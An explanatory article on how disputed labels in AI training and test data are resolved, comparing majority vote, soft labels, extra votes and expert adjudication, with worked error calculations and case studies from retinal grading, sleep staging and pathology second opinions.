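# Sending disputed training labels to discussion or expert review

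## What can be done with a disputed label

Data labelling means attaching judgments to examples used to train or test an AI system. A label may record that a photograph of a retina shows disease, that a comment is abusive, or that one chatbot answer is better than another. The raters may be people or AI models, and they often disagree. Most projects collect several labels for each item and combine them by majority vote, averaging or a statistical model, which is called aggregation. The main alternative is escalation, which sends disputed items to a slower or more expert stage of review. They may go to a specialist, a discussion among the raters, a debate, or whoever writes the labelling rules.

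A contested item is an example that independent raters labeled differently. In one such case, a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet, and the chatbot gives a plan for cutting the dose to zero over four days. Two of the three raters who read the exchange label the answer safe, and one labels it harmful.

### Options for one split vote

Under majority vote, the dataset records "safe" and omits the objection. This takes little work and is usually right, but readers of the finished dataset can't tell this item from one that all three raters called safe.

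Averaging gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two labels and the cut-off is one half. On a longer scale it can mislead. If three raters score harm from 1 to 5 and choose 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2.67. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 have the same average, although none of those raters saw anything alarming. A soft label preserves some of the disagreement by using the proportions of the vote as the training target. If two raters choose "safe" and one chooses "harmful", the target is 67% safe and 33% harmful.

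The project could also ask more raters to label the answer. Two more votes would turn the 2–1 split into 4–1, 3–2 or 2–3, which helps if the dissenter misread the answer. But if a third of all competent raters would call the answer harmful, fifty more votes would only make the estimate of that share more precise.

Some projects delete the item. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), which describes a dataset of the positions people take on various topics, excludes examples whose ambiguity its reviewers cannot resolve, partly so that hard cases do not lower the agreement score. The higher score then applies to an easier dataset. Users will still ask ambiguous questions, such as those about their tablets, and a model trained without such items will not have been trained to handle them.

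The project might escalate the exchange to a pharmacist, who would want to know which drug the user takes. Some blood-pressure drugs, including beta blockers, can cause a dangerous rebound when a patient stops too fast, so the pharmacist may well side with the minority. This is adjudication, in which an expert or a panel decides after the first labels are in. The three raters could instead deliberate, exchanging reasons before each keeps or changes their label. Either way, the project pays for extra time, and the resulting labels can still be wrong.

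The choice of label matters because a model learns whatever target it gets. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to estimate the probability q that an answer is harmful, using the standard penalty −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)], where t is the label. For a single item the penalty is smallest when q equals t, so a majority label of "safe" moves the estimate towards 0, the soft label moves it towards one third, and a pharmacist's verdict of "harmful" moves it towards 1. If the developer blocks every answer that scores above 25%, the majority label trains the classifier to allow this plan, while the other two train it to block the plan. One item changes little, but a policy for all contested items can change which answers the classifier blocks, since many contested items lie close to the threshold.

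Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of bad labels in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, tests whether a detector can spot hallucinations, which here means statements that contradict the supplied documents or have no basis in them. When they fine-tuned a small language model on versions of the training set with deliberately corrupted labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell slightly, from 0.663 with clean labels to between 0.631 and 0.643. The effect on testing was much larger. One detector, a language model prompted with a few examples, reached 93% accuracy against test labels from another language model and 74% against human labels.

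### Why raters disagree

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They argue that the right fix depends on where the problem arose, and that teams often apply the wrong one. The raters could have disagreed about the blood-pressure answer for any of five reasons.

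A rater may have made a careless mistake, such as reading "four days" as "four weeks". Harvey and colleagues' interviewees attributed most such mistakes to fatigue or to shortcuts like judging a text by its keywords. Feedback and retraining make these mistakes less common, and adding another rater's vote usually corrects the label.

The raters may lack context. The exchange does not name the drug, so nobody can know whether four days is too fast. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Raters tend to fill such gaps themselves, and *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of work on labelling toxic comments, points out that they do so in different ways. Collecting more votes, or asking an expert who sees the same incomplete text, then only adds more guesses. The remedy is to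 supply the missing facts or, failing that, to set the item aside.

The rules may be unclear. The codebook, the written definitions and examples that tell raters how to label, may not settle whether medical advice without a warning to see a doctor counts as harmful. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the simpler example of the phrase "Berlin decided", in which a rater could reasonably tag "Berlin" as either a place or an organisation. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a study of instructions for crowd workers, uses "ambiguity" only for cases where even an expert would not know what to do. A pharmacist could label such an item, but the next pharmacist would have no reason to choose the same label, so the item should go to the person who can amend the codebook.

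The case for escalating a disputed label is clearest when the dispute comes from a lack of expertise. The two raters who chose "safe" may never have heard of rebound effects. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which builds a dataset of medical hallucinations, uses both medical experts, who adjudicate with their training and judgment, and fact-checkers, who compare the text with authoritative published sources. Both decide whether an error flagged by earlier raters is real and how serious it is before reading the comments attached to it. A fact-checker could settle the rebound question from a reference book, but whether the chatbot's tone would lead an anxious patient to skip a doctor's appointment is more a matter of judgment.

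Finally, the raters may hold different values. One may think that adults are entitled to a direct answer about their own medicine, and another that a chatbot should never help anyone stop a prescription. The sources disagree about the remedy. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions and a refined set of labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that for truly subjective tasks, no instructions can fully define the concept and still match how people use it. They think the project should keep the disagreement and analyse it. They recount how researchers who classified television programmes by violence worked hard to make their raters agree. The resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

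A company that must enforce one policy on medical advice needs instructions that lead raters to the same answer, whatever their own opinions, but a project that wants to know what users find acceptable should ask them. Kraus and Kroll did this when choosing between two filters for a workplace chatbot. The filters gave different verdicts on 1,011 of 7,795 questions, so the researchers presented 50 of the disputed questions to 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users, and chose the stricter filter based on their answers.

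The mix of causes varies with the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, cites work by Sandri and colleagues that found subjectivity to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. Counting beads in a photograph would presumably give a very different result. One way to tell the causes apart is to show the same rater the same item again some weeks later, because the rater will repeat a judgement they believe in but probably not a slip. Almost nobody does this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. They also describe managers who assumed every low-agreement label was a rater's error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

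### From first votes to a final label

In an escalation pipeline, raters first label items without seeing one another's answers, because raters who copy each other will agree even when they are wrong.

Projects then use a trigger to select which items to escalate. The simplest trigger is any split vote. Projects with numerical ratings can set a minimum gap. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems that each involve several images, escalates an item when two reviewers contradict each other or when their ratings differ by at least 2 points. Projects can also escalate an item before anyone has voted, if a model predicts that raters would disagree.

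For votes among categories, a common measure is vote entropy, which rises as a vote becomes more even. In its normalised form it is

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where the sum runs over the labels, p is the share of the vote that each label received, and n is the number of raters. Unanimity gives 0, and a vote in which every rater picks a different label gives 1. For a 2–1 split among three raters the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Their terms in the sum are 0.390 and 0.528, which add up to 0.918. Dividing by log₂ 3, or 1.585, gives D = 0.58.

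Three raters choosing between two labels can produce only a score of 0 or 0.58, so any threshold between those values means reviewing every split vote. Scores from panels of different sizes are also hard to compare. A 3–2 vote among five raters has D = 0.42, lower than the score for a 2–1 vote, even though it is closer. A project with mixed panel sizes needs a separate threshold for each size, or it can divide by the logarithm of the number of labels instead.

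A disputed label can go to one expert or a panel for review, or back to the raters for discussion. In *OMIBench*, a senior expert reads the item's full history and issues a binding decision. The expert may keep the original version, adopt the second reviewer's revision, or rewrite the item and explain why.

The outcome of the discussion or expert review becomes the final label. If the project measures accuracy against it, it is also the reference label, the one that counts as correct. A careful project keeps the original votes too, because a 2–1 vote that an expert overturned is useful evidence about the raters and the codebook. The last step is to use that evidence to revise the codebook. For example, if pharmacists keep overturning "safe" on advice about stopping medicines, the codebook needs a paragraph on stopping medicines, so that later raters can settle such items without a pharmacist.

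### How much review can fix

To see the gains and limits of escalation, suppose three raters label each of 10,000 items, choosing between two possible labels. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

All three raters are right on 51.2% of the items (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), or 80 items. They disagree on the other 4,800. The majority is right on 3,840 of these and wrong on 960. Majority vote therefore mislabels 1,040 items, or 10.4%, when the 80 unanimous errors are included.

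If every split item goes to an expert who is right 95% of the time, the expert gets 240 of the 4,800 wrong. The 80 unanimous errors never reach the expert, so 320 items, or 3.2%, remain wrong. The gain is large, but the expert spends most of the time confirming labels the majority already had right, and overturns a correct majority on 192 items.

Suppose the project instead collects two more ordinary votes on each split item. A correct 2–1 majority is overturned only if both new raters err, which happens 4% of the time and makes 154 items wrong. A wrong majority is overturned only if both new raters are right, which happens 64% of the time, so 346 items stay wrong. With the 80 unanimous errors, that makes about 579 wrong labels, or 5.8%. This takes 9,600 ordinary votes, compared with 4,800 expert readings. Collecting five votes on every item from the start would have given the same labels,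 because two new raters cannot outvote three who agree, but it would have taken 10,400 more votes.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that raters make errors independently, but real items differ in difficulty, and some mislead most raters. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 items resemble the blood-pressure answer, which sounds sensible to anyone without training. Each rater is right on only 20% of these items and 86.7% of the rest. The average rater is still right 80% of the time, and no rater copies another. The expert is still right 95% of the time on every kind of item.

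| | Independent errors | 1,000 trap items |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one rater | 80% | 80% |
| Items with a split vote | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 80 | 533 |
| Wrong after majority vote | 1,040 (10.4%) | 1,333 (13.3%) |
| Wrong after two more votes on each split | 579 (5.8%) | 1,115 (11.2%) |
| Wrong after expert review of each split | 320 (3.2%) | 713 (7.1%) |

With the traps in place, the raters agree more often but the labels are worse. A manager who judged quality by agreement would prefer the dataset with more errors. The extra votes nearly halved the error rate when errors were independent, but now they barely reduce it. On the trap items, they raise the number of wrong labels from 896 to 942, because each new rater is likely to make the same mistake.

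Expert review still removes almost half the errors, but it cannot reduce them below 533. The remaining 533 are shared errors, where all three raters make the same mistake and there is no disagreement to trigger a review. Even an expert who was never wrong would therefore leave 5.3% of the dataset mislabelled. Adding more experts would help only if they were also sent items on which the raters agree.

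### Current practice

Dataset papers from 2026 differ widely in when they send a label to discussion or expert review. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of conversations in which an AI tutor might undermine a student's learning, for example by handing over the answer. Twenty-four crowd workers checked whether the conversations fitted the risks they were written to illustrate. Three workers voted on each item, choosing "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and a senior researcher in the learning sciences decided the label only when all three chose differently. That happened on 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%. This rule corresponds to a vote entropy threshold of 1, the highest possible.

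Every 2–1 split went to the majority. In one example from Hazra and colleagues, a student asks the tutor to check some reasoning. Two workers judged that the request did not fit its assigned risk, one judged that it did, and "not aligned" became the final label without review. This rule keeps the senior researcher's workload small, but in the calculation above, every error that review could have corrected was in a 2–1 split. The same project was stricter at an earlier stage, where two undergraduates checked the science in each item. Two raters who disagree cannot form a majority, so they discussed each disagreement, and a third reviewer decided if they still disagreed.

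*EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset for extracting events from documents, does return 2–1 splits to the lone dissenter, who sees the other two labels and tries again. An expert decides if the disagreement remains. If all three raters differ, all three start again. This will catch many slips, but in a 2–1 split it puts pressure only on the dissenter. When errors are independent, the dissenter is right on 960 of the 4,800 splits. On the trap items, the dissenter is right on 384 of 480, and if a correct dissenter gives way, all three raters agree on a wrong label and the disagreement is no longer visible.

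Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-EVAL*, kept the most complete record. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents notice risks and act safely while carrying out tasks, and it uses language models as judges. To check the judges, three people independently labelled each of 243 items. All three agreed on 165, two agreed on 67, and each chose a different label on 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases, and the researchers stored the final labels separately from the individual votes. They had already dropped eight other items, four because they had no clear user request and four because several labels were defensible.

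In the same data, disagreement among five model judges was a useful sign of error. When the judges were unanimous, they matched the final human label on 84 of 86 items. On whether an agent's action was safe, unanimous judges matched it on 37 of 38 items, while judges who reached only a majority matched it on 29 of 46. Reviewing the split items would therefore cover most of the judges' mistakes but leave the two unanimous ones in the data.

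In the first round of labelling for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues collected more votes on harder sentences. Two raters judged each sentence. If they disagreed, the team added two more, and if fewer than three of those four agreed, it added another two. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the team removed several weak raters, whom it had identified with a statistical model of rater accuracy, and collected three votes on every sentence.

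The TRIVIA+ raters also seem to have shared some errors. After training, individual raters were right about 77% of the time, and when two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If two equally accurate raters made independent errors on a two-way choice, they would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed. The TRIVIA+ raters chose among four labels, so independent errors should match even less often. Some sentences therefore probably misled both raters in the same way, and a procedure that stops at two matching votes accepts those wrong labels without further review.

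It is hard to tell how common each of these procedures is, because many papers do not report which they used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that adjudication is among the details often left out. Cost may explain why some projects do little of it. To check their automated method, the researchers hand-labelled another 72 tasks from a separate set of papers. Two raters worked independently and then discussed every disagreement, and a third person settled the cases still open. The researchers estimated the cost of staff time at about €6,300, or nearly €90 a task.

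*OMIBench* adds a check that does not depend on disagreement. Every week, senior reviewers rejudge a random 5% of the labelled or modified examples without knowing who labelled them first. In the calculation with trap items, a 5% sample of the unanimous labels would contain 320 items, about 27 of them wrong. With independent errors, it would contain 260 items, about four of them wrong. Rechecking a sample of that size corrects very few labels, but it can show that raters are agreeing on mistakes.

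## Eye specialists who discuss retinal photographs until they agree

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of vision loss, so screening programmes have trained graders rate photographs of patients' retinas. Graders often disagree, which is a problem when their ratings are used to train or test an AI system. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists discuss every photograph they disagreed about until all three gave the same grade. Later studies of medical labelling built on this protocol.

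### Five grades and a red dot

The specialists used a five-grade scale for retinopathy, which Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models*. A retina with no abnormalities has no retinopathy. Microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls, indicate mild disease. Bleeding within the retina or leaked deposits indicate moderate disease. Severe disease involves many haemorrhages and veins with a beaded outline. In proliferative disease, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed.

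The grade can depend on a single small mark. A microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage can both look like a red dot. If the dot is the only finding, a grader who takes it for a microaneurysm records mild disease, one who takes it for a haemorrhage records moderate disease, and one who thinks it is dust on the camera lens records a healthy eye. Moderate disease is the usual threshold for referring a patient to a specialist.

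Each of the three specialists first graded every photograph alone. If any grades differed, the three reviewed the photograph, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus, which became the reference label. Krause and colleagues call this adjudication, but it is also deliberation, since the panel consisted of the original raters.

### What the majority missed

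The test set had 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, and the consensus graded 210 of them as moderate retinopathy or worse. Working alone, the specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of those 210 (their sensitivity), and a majority vote of their first grades found 88.1%. The group identified the other 25 photographs (11.9%) only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as showing no retinopathy. Each specialist had also graded about 99% of the remaining 1,603 photographs as below moderate, in agreement with the consensus.

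The majority vote's errors were mostly grades that were too low. Where the consensus differed from the majority grade, it was higher on 97 photographs and lower on 16. Of the 125 photographs that the consensus graded as mild, the majority had called 58 healthy. One would expect this when the marks are faint, because a specialist who spots a lesion can point it out to the others in a discussion, but two colleagues who missed it can outvote that specialist.

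Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussions, graded the same photographs. Their majority vote found 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases. It differed from the consensus on 193 photographs across all grades, and a retina specialist assigned each difference a likely cause. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, artefacts such as marks left by dust or the lens for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%. Missed microaneurysms usually made the ophthalmologists' grade too low, while artefacts usually made it too high. The same artefact often appeared on many images, so a panel that had recognised it once could correct it repeatedly.

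The discussions also changed how the specialists applied the scale. They found that the written definitions did not settle some cases, such as whether many haemorrhages in a photograph centred on the macula, the area used for sharp vision, indicated moderate or severe disease. Many disagreements disappeared once the three agreed on more precise boundaries. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice.

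A separate rating for swelling of the macula exposed a simpler problem with the codebook. Some specialists had flagged any fatty deposit within two disc diameters of the centre of the macula, while the protocol called for one. (The disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye.) The panel rechecked the affected images, and Krause and colleagues left the specialists' independent ratings for swelling out of their later analyses. A majority vote would have given every image a label without revealing that the specialists were using different rules.

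Two specialists had surely overlooked lesions in some of the 11.9% of cases, but other cases may have been graded moderate only once the panel agreed where that grade begins. Krause and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of case.

### Where the expensive labels went

Discussion takes a lot of specialist time, so the team used it on very few images. The model learned from 1,665,151 photographs with labels that took less effort to produce, most of them from the graders of an existing screening programme. The specialists adjudicated 3,737 other photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set. The team used these to choose the model's settings, such as the image resolution, learning rate and network design. The adjudicated test set was separate.

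This division is sensible because random errors in a very large training set partly cancel out, while errors in a tuning set can lead developers to pick the wrong model and errors in a test set distort the reported result. The TRIVIA+ experiments described earlier showed the same contrast between training and test labels.

Krause and colleagues go further and conclude that the small adjudicated set allowed substantial improvements in the model. Their main evidence is a rise in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen photograph with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUCs below are for detecting moderate or worse disease.

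| Reference label | Earlier model | Earlier model, higher resolution | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The new model gained 0.044 when measured against the consensus. Higher resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of that. The rest came from several other changes, including more training images, a newer network design and a wider search for good settings. The adjudicated images guided that search, so they may well have helped. But the team did not tune the same system on majority-vote labels for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how much the discussions contributed. They left training on adjudicated labels to future work.

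The study makes a better case for using adjudication to measure progress. For detecting mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution seemed to improve the AUC by only about 1% when measured against the majority labels, but against the consensus labels the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The likely reason is that a microaneurysm covers a pixel or less at the earlier model's resolution and nearly seven pixels at the new one. If the majority vote has labelled eyes with microaneurysms as healthy, detecting them doesn't improve a model's score. The consensus labels also gave narrower confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped.

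All these numbers are based on taking the consensus as the truth. The team had no later diagnosis or second type of scan to check it against. The specialists had an advantage over the ophthalmologists because they were scored against a standard they had helped to set. Any error all three specialists shared would also have remained in the consensus, so a model that found a microaneurysm they had all missed would have been marked wrong.

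*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a later study (2019) in Thailand's screening programme, had a larger risk of this kind. It compared an algorithm with the programme's own graders. When the two agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication, their shared grade became the reference label, so if they gave the same wrong grade, both were scored as correct.

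### Discussion without a meeting

If a consensus reflects what is in the photograph, other panels should reach the same one. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) gave the same 499 images to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel met in person, and the other four worked online, where members took turns reviewing each disputed image until they agreed. Two of the online panels also filled in a structured rubric about the features they saw.

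The study measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The online panels scored between 0.921 and 0.963 against the panel that met in person. The individual specialists in the Krause study scored between 0.80 and 0.91 against their own panel's consensus, on different images. The rubric reduced the number of rounds needed to reach agreement.

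This is good evidence that the outcome doesn't depend much on who sits on the panel or whether its members meet in person. It can't rule out errors common among retina specialists. The scores also include the images that everyone agreed on from the start, so they are weaker evidence about the hard ones.

Online review leaves a written record. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether other graders could learn from it. Three retina specialists had labelled 499 images for four eye diseases and disagreed on 170 of them. The researchers sorted these 170 images by the cause of disagreement and formed 36 pairs with the same cause and the same final labels. Ten less specialised eye-care professionals labelled one image from each pair, received feedback on their mistakes, and then labelled the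 other. Some saw only the correct answers, while the rest also read the specialists' comments.

Those who read the comments strongly agreed that they understood the reasoning behind the answer in 49.1% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the others. They were also more likely to say they would change how they graded. Their accuracy improved significantly more than the others' on only one of the four diseases, a blockage of the retinal artery, where it rose from 83% to 93%. On diabetic retinopathy it stayed at 61%.

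One significant result out of four is weak support. If the comments had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 19% of the time. The readers' confidence also fell more than the other group's. The researchers suggest that seeing specialists argue may have shown the readers how hard the cases were, which would be a useful lesson. But the comments were a by-product of labelling, and some were vague or only a single remark long, so discussions written for learners might teach more.

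### Experts who could not agree

Expert discussion has had less clear results with sleep recordings. Technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists label 1,920 windows independently, and the technologists disagreed on 29% of them.

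The three then met to discuss 30 of the disputed windows. They could declare a window unresolvable, but they reached a unanimous label on all 30. The majority vote matched those labels poorly, with a kappa of 0.54. One technologist's original labels matched them hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02. Low scores are partly to be expected when every window in the sample is disputed, but 0.02 is still strikingly low.

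Some of the causes of disagreement had nothing to do with skill. The technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. Some had gone through a recording more than once and knew the patient's patterns better. Three of the 30 disputes disappeared once the group settled a nearby earlier window, which suggests a project could save expert time by finding the windows that set off a chain of disagreements. Many windows also contained more than one stage, so no single label could be fully correct for them.

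Social pressure may also contribute to perfect agreement in a meeting. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) began with live sessions and noticed that the person who was most dominant or seemed most expert sometimes swayed the discussion. Meeting by video call did not remove the problem. They therefore built an online system that hid the experts' identities and required them to cite a rule from the scoring guidelines for every decision.

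In the main study, twelve panels of three experts each labelled one night of sleep. They disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%. After every panel member had reviewed the disputed windows once, 37% of the disputes remained, so about 16% of all windows still had no agreed label. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about whether a particular feature was present, especially the slow waves typical of deep sleep.

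The technologists in the meeting had unlimited time and the online experts had one turn each, so the gap between 30 out of 30 in the meeting and 63% online doesn't show that the technologists gave in to one another. But requiring consensus makes it impossible to tell persuasion from fatigue or deference, whereas letting disputes stand at least marks the doubtful labels. The online process still significantly reduced the share of sleep classed as REM, which doctors use in diagnosing several disorders. The researchers paid each expert $112.50 for the first labels and one round of review, or about $4,050 in total for 86 hours of recordings.

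### Reference standards in 2025 and 2026

Recent retinal studies often use something simpler than the full consensus protocol. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the evidence behind eye-imaging AI approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Of the 131 studies they found, 29 compared a device with human graders and had no additional reference standard. Yan and colleagues found that 37 of the 41 studies in their review used public datasets. They rated eight of the 41 at high risk of bias in the reference standard, sometimes because the researchers had accepted a dataset's existing labels without checking them. The models in their review were weakest on mild disease, detecting 72% of cases on the five-grade scale. The majority vote in the Krause study also did poorly on mild disease, missing almost half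 of cases.

A common compromise is to have two graders label each photograph and a senior specialist decide when they disagree. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, used two optometrists and a retina specialist in this way. This arrangement takes far less work than a panel, but the specialist never sees cases that both optometrists missed. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a 2026 study in Italy, relied on a single ophthalmologist, so it had no disagreements to resolve.

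Better images can partly replace discussion. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report the trials behind the US approval of AEYE-DS, a screening system made by the company that employs several of them. The reference label was a simple majority vote of three graders. But the graders saw four widefield photographs of each eye, taken with the pupil dilated, and a scan of the retina's layers, while the AI had one ordinary photograph per eye. The extra images can reveal a lesion that every grader would miss on the ordinary photograph, and that discussing disputed images would therefore not catch.

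Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, used a process closer to the 2017 protocol. Three retina specialists in Seoul labelled 6,904 photographs and reviewed their disagreements after seeing one another's labels, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any that remained. A majority vote of the specialists' first labels identified 97.4% of the diabetic retinopathy cases in the final labels, but only 84.5% of the cases of age-related macular degeneration, another common cause of vision loss. The specialists had agreed much less about macular degeneration, with one marking it on 7.8% of photographs and another on 17.4%. Review therefore added little to these specialists' yes-or-no labels for diabetic retinopathy, but it helped more with macular degeneration.

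The senior ophthalmologist could not decide on 131 photographs for macular degeneration and 47 for diabetic retinopathy, and Baek and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. Clinics can't exclude borderline photographs, because those patients still need a decision about referral.

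## Second opinions on biopsies and mammograms

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, and like the eye specialists, they often disagree. A laboratory can't convene a panel for every slide, so it needs a rule for when to get a second opinion. Two large simulations, one of skin biopsies and one of breast biopsies, compared such rules. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe instead have two radiologists read every mammogram, and colleagues review the ones they disagree about. These programmes also learn later which women developed cancer, which provides a check on the reviewers that the retinal studies lacked.

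### Ten rules for checking a skin biopsy

In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019), Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues had 187 US pathologists read samples of moles and melanomas. Each pathologist read 48 of the 240 samples alone and placed each one in one of five classes: harmless mole, moderately abnormal mole, severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ (confined to the skin's top layer), thin invasive melanoma, and thicker invasive melanoma. Three experienced pathologists, all co-authors of the study, had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each sample.

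The researchers simulated second opinions instead of having pathologists review each other's work. They combined the independent readings in every possible order, which produced about 11.6 million sets of three. If the first two readings agreed, that diagnosis was final. If they differed, the researchers added the third and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

A single reader differed from the reference 47.9% of the time. The rate is high partly because the researchers deliberately included many borderline samples. A second opinion on every sample lowered it only to 44.8%. Readers wanted a second opinion on only 43.4% of their readings, and getting one just for those lowered the rate to 45.5%, about three quarters of the improvement from getting one every time.

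Requiring a second opinion when the first diagnosis was melanoma did not help. Misclassification was 48.0% when only diagnoses of thicker melanoma got a second opinion, and 48.5% when every diagnosis of melanoma did. Laboratories nevertheless favour such rules. The pathologists reported that their laboratories' policies would require a second opinion on 47.8% of the samples they had diagnosed as thicker melanoma, but on only 10.5% of those they had diagnosed as harmless.

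Such a rule corrects mistakes in only one direction. If the first reader mistakes a thicker melanoma for a harmless mole, nobody reviews the diagnosis and the mistake stands. A correct diagnosis does go to review, where two colleagues can outvote it. When the rule covered only diagnoses of thicker melanoma, the error rate on true thicker melanomas rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. The rule also removed some diagnoses that were too severe, which roughly offset the added errors.

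### Why diagnoses stayed too low

Most of the pathologists' errors were diagnoses less severe than the reference. Single readers made this error 41.6% of the time, and the rate was 41.7% when every sample got a second opinion. With second opinions, the rate of overly severe diagnoses fell from 6.3% to 3.1%.

Much of this difference is arithmetic, because majority voting makes a mistake rarer only when fewer than half of readers make it. Under the study's rules, the final diagnosis is too low whenever at least two of the three readers diagnose too low. If each reader does so independently with probability u, the final diagnosis is too low with probability u²(3 − 2u). That is 2.8% when u is 10%, 50% when u is 50%, and 65% when u is 60%.

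| Reference diagnosis | Too low, one reader | Too low, every sample reviewed | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately abnormal mole | 62.8% | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 54.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 48.1% | 47.7% | 47.2% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% | 19.0% |

For thicker melanoma, review should have helped much more than it did. Some of those samples probably misled most readers, which produced shared errors.

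But some of the low diagnoses may reflect a different threshold rather than an oversight. Piepkorn and colleagues point out that the features pathologists look for, such as asymmetry and irregular cell nuclei, vary continuously, and nothing in the tissue marks where a moderate abnormality becomes a severe one. If the reference panel drew that line lower than most pathologists do, those pathologists would be counted as diagnosing too low, however carefully they looked.

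Second opinions made the diagnoses more consistent. Two single readings of the same sample matched 54.8% of the time, and two reviewed diagnoses matched 64.3%. Agreement rose by 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 3.1.

### Who gives the second opinion

Who reviewed the samples mattered more than which samples were reviewed. Of the 187 pathologists, 74 were dermatopathologists, who have specialist training or certification in diagnosing skin tissue, and the rest were general pathologists. General pathologists erred 52.8% of the time alone and 50.1% of the time when other general pathologists reviewed their diagnoses. When dermatopathologists gave both the second opinion and any third, the rate fell to 40.7%. Dermatopathologists' reviews also reduced the rate of diagnoses that were not severe enough from 46.7% to 37.4%, while general pathologists' reviews did not reduce it.

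A dermatopathologist working alone, however, erred 40.5% of the time. A laboratory with a dermatopathologist available for every sample would therefore gain no accuracy by having a general pathologist read it first. A laboratory with fewer specialists could consult them only when two general pathologists disagree. This reduced the error rate to 46.0%, achieving more than half of the possible improvement. The specialists would see a little under half of the samples if general pathologists disagree about as often as the whole group did. Three dermatopathologists together did best, with an error rate of 36.7%. Specialists may do better partly because they set the boundaries between classes roughly where the reference panel did.

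### Breast biopsies and the cost of review

Second opinions worked better on breast tissue. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, had earlier used the same simulation method with 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies. The four possible diagnoses were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. A single reader was wrong 24.7% of the time. Getting a second opinion on every sample reduced the error rate to 18.1% and the rate of diagnoses that were too mild from 14.8% to 12.1%. This fits the arithmetic above, since most readers were right about most of these samples.

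Atypia was the exception. Single readers misclassified it 52.2% of the time, and no rule brought the rate below 34%. The first two readers disagreed so often that 55.9% of atypia cases needed a third reader.

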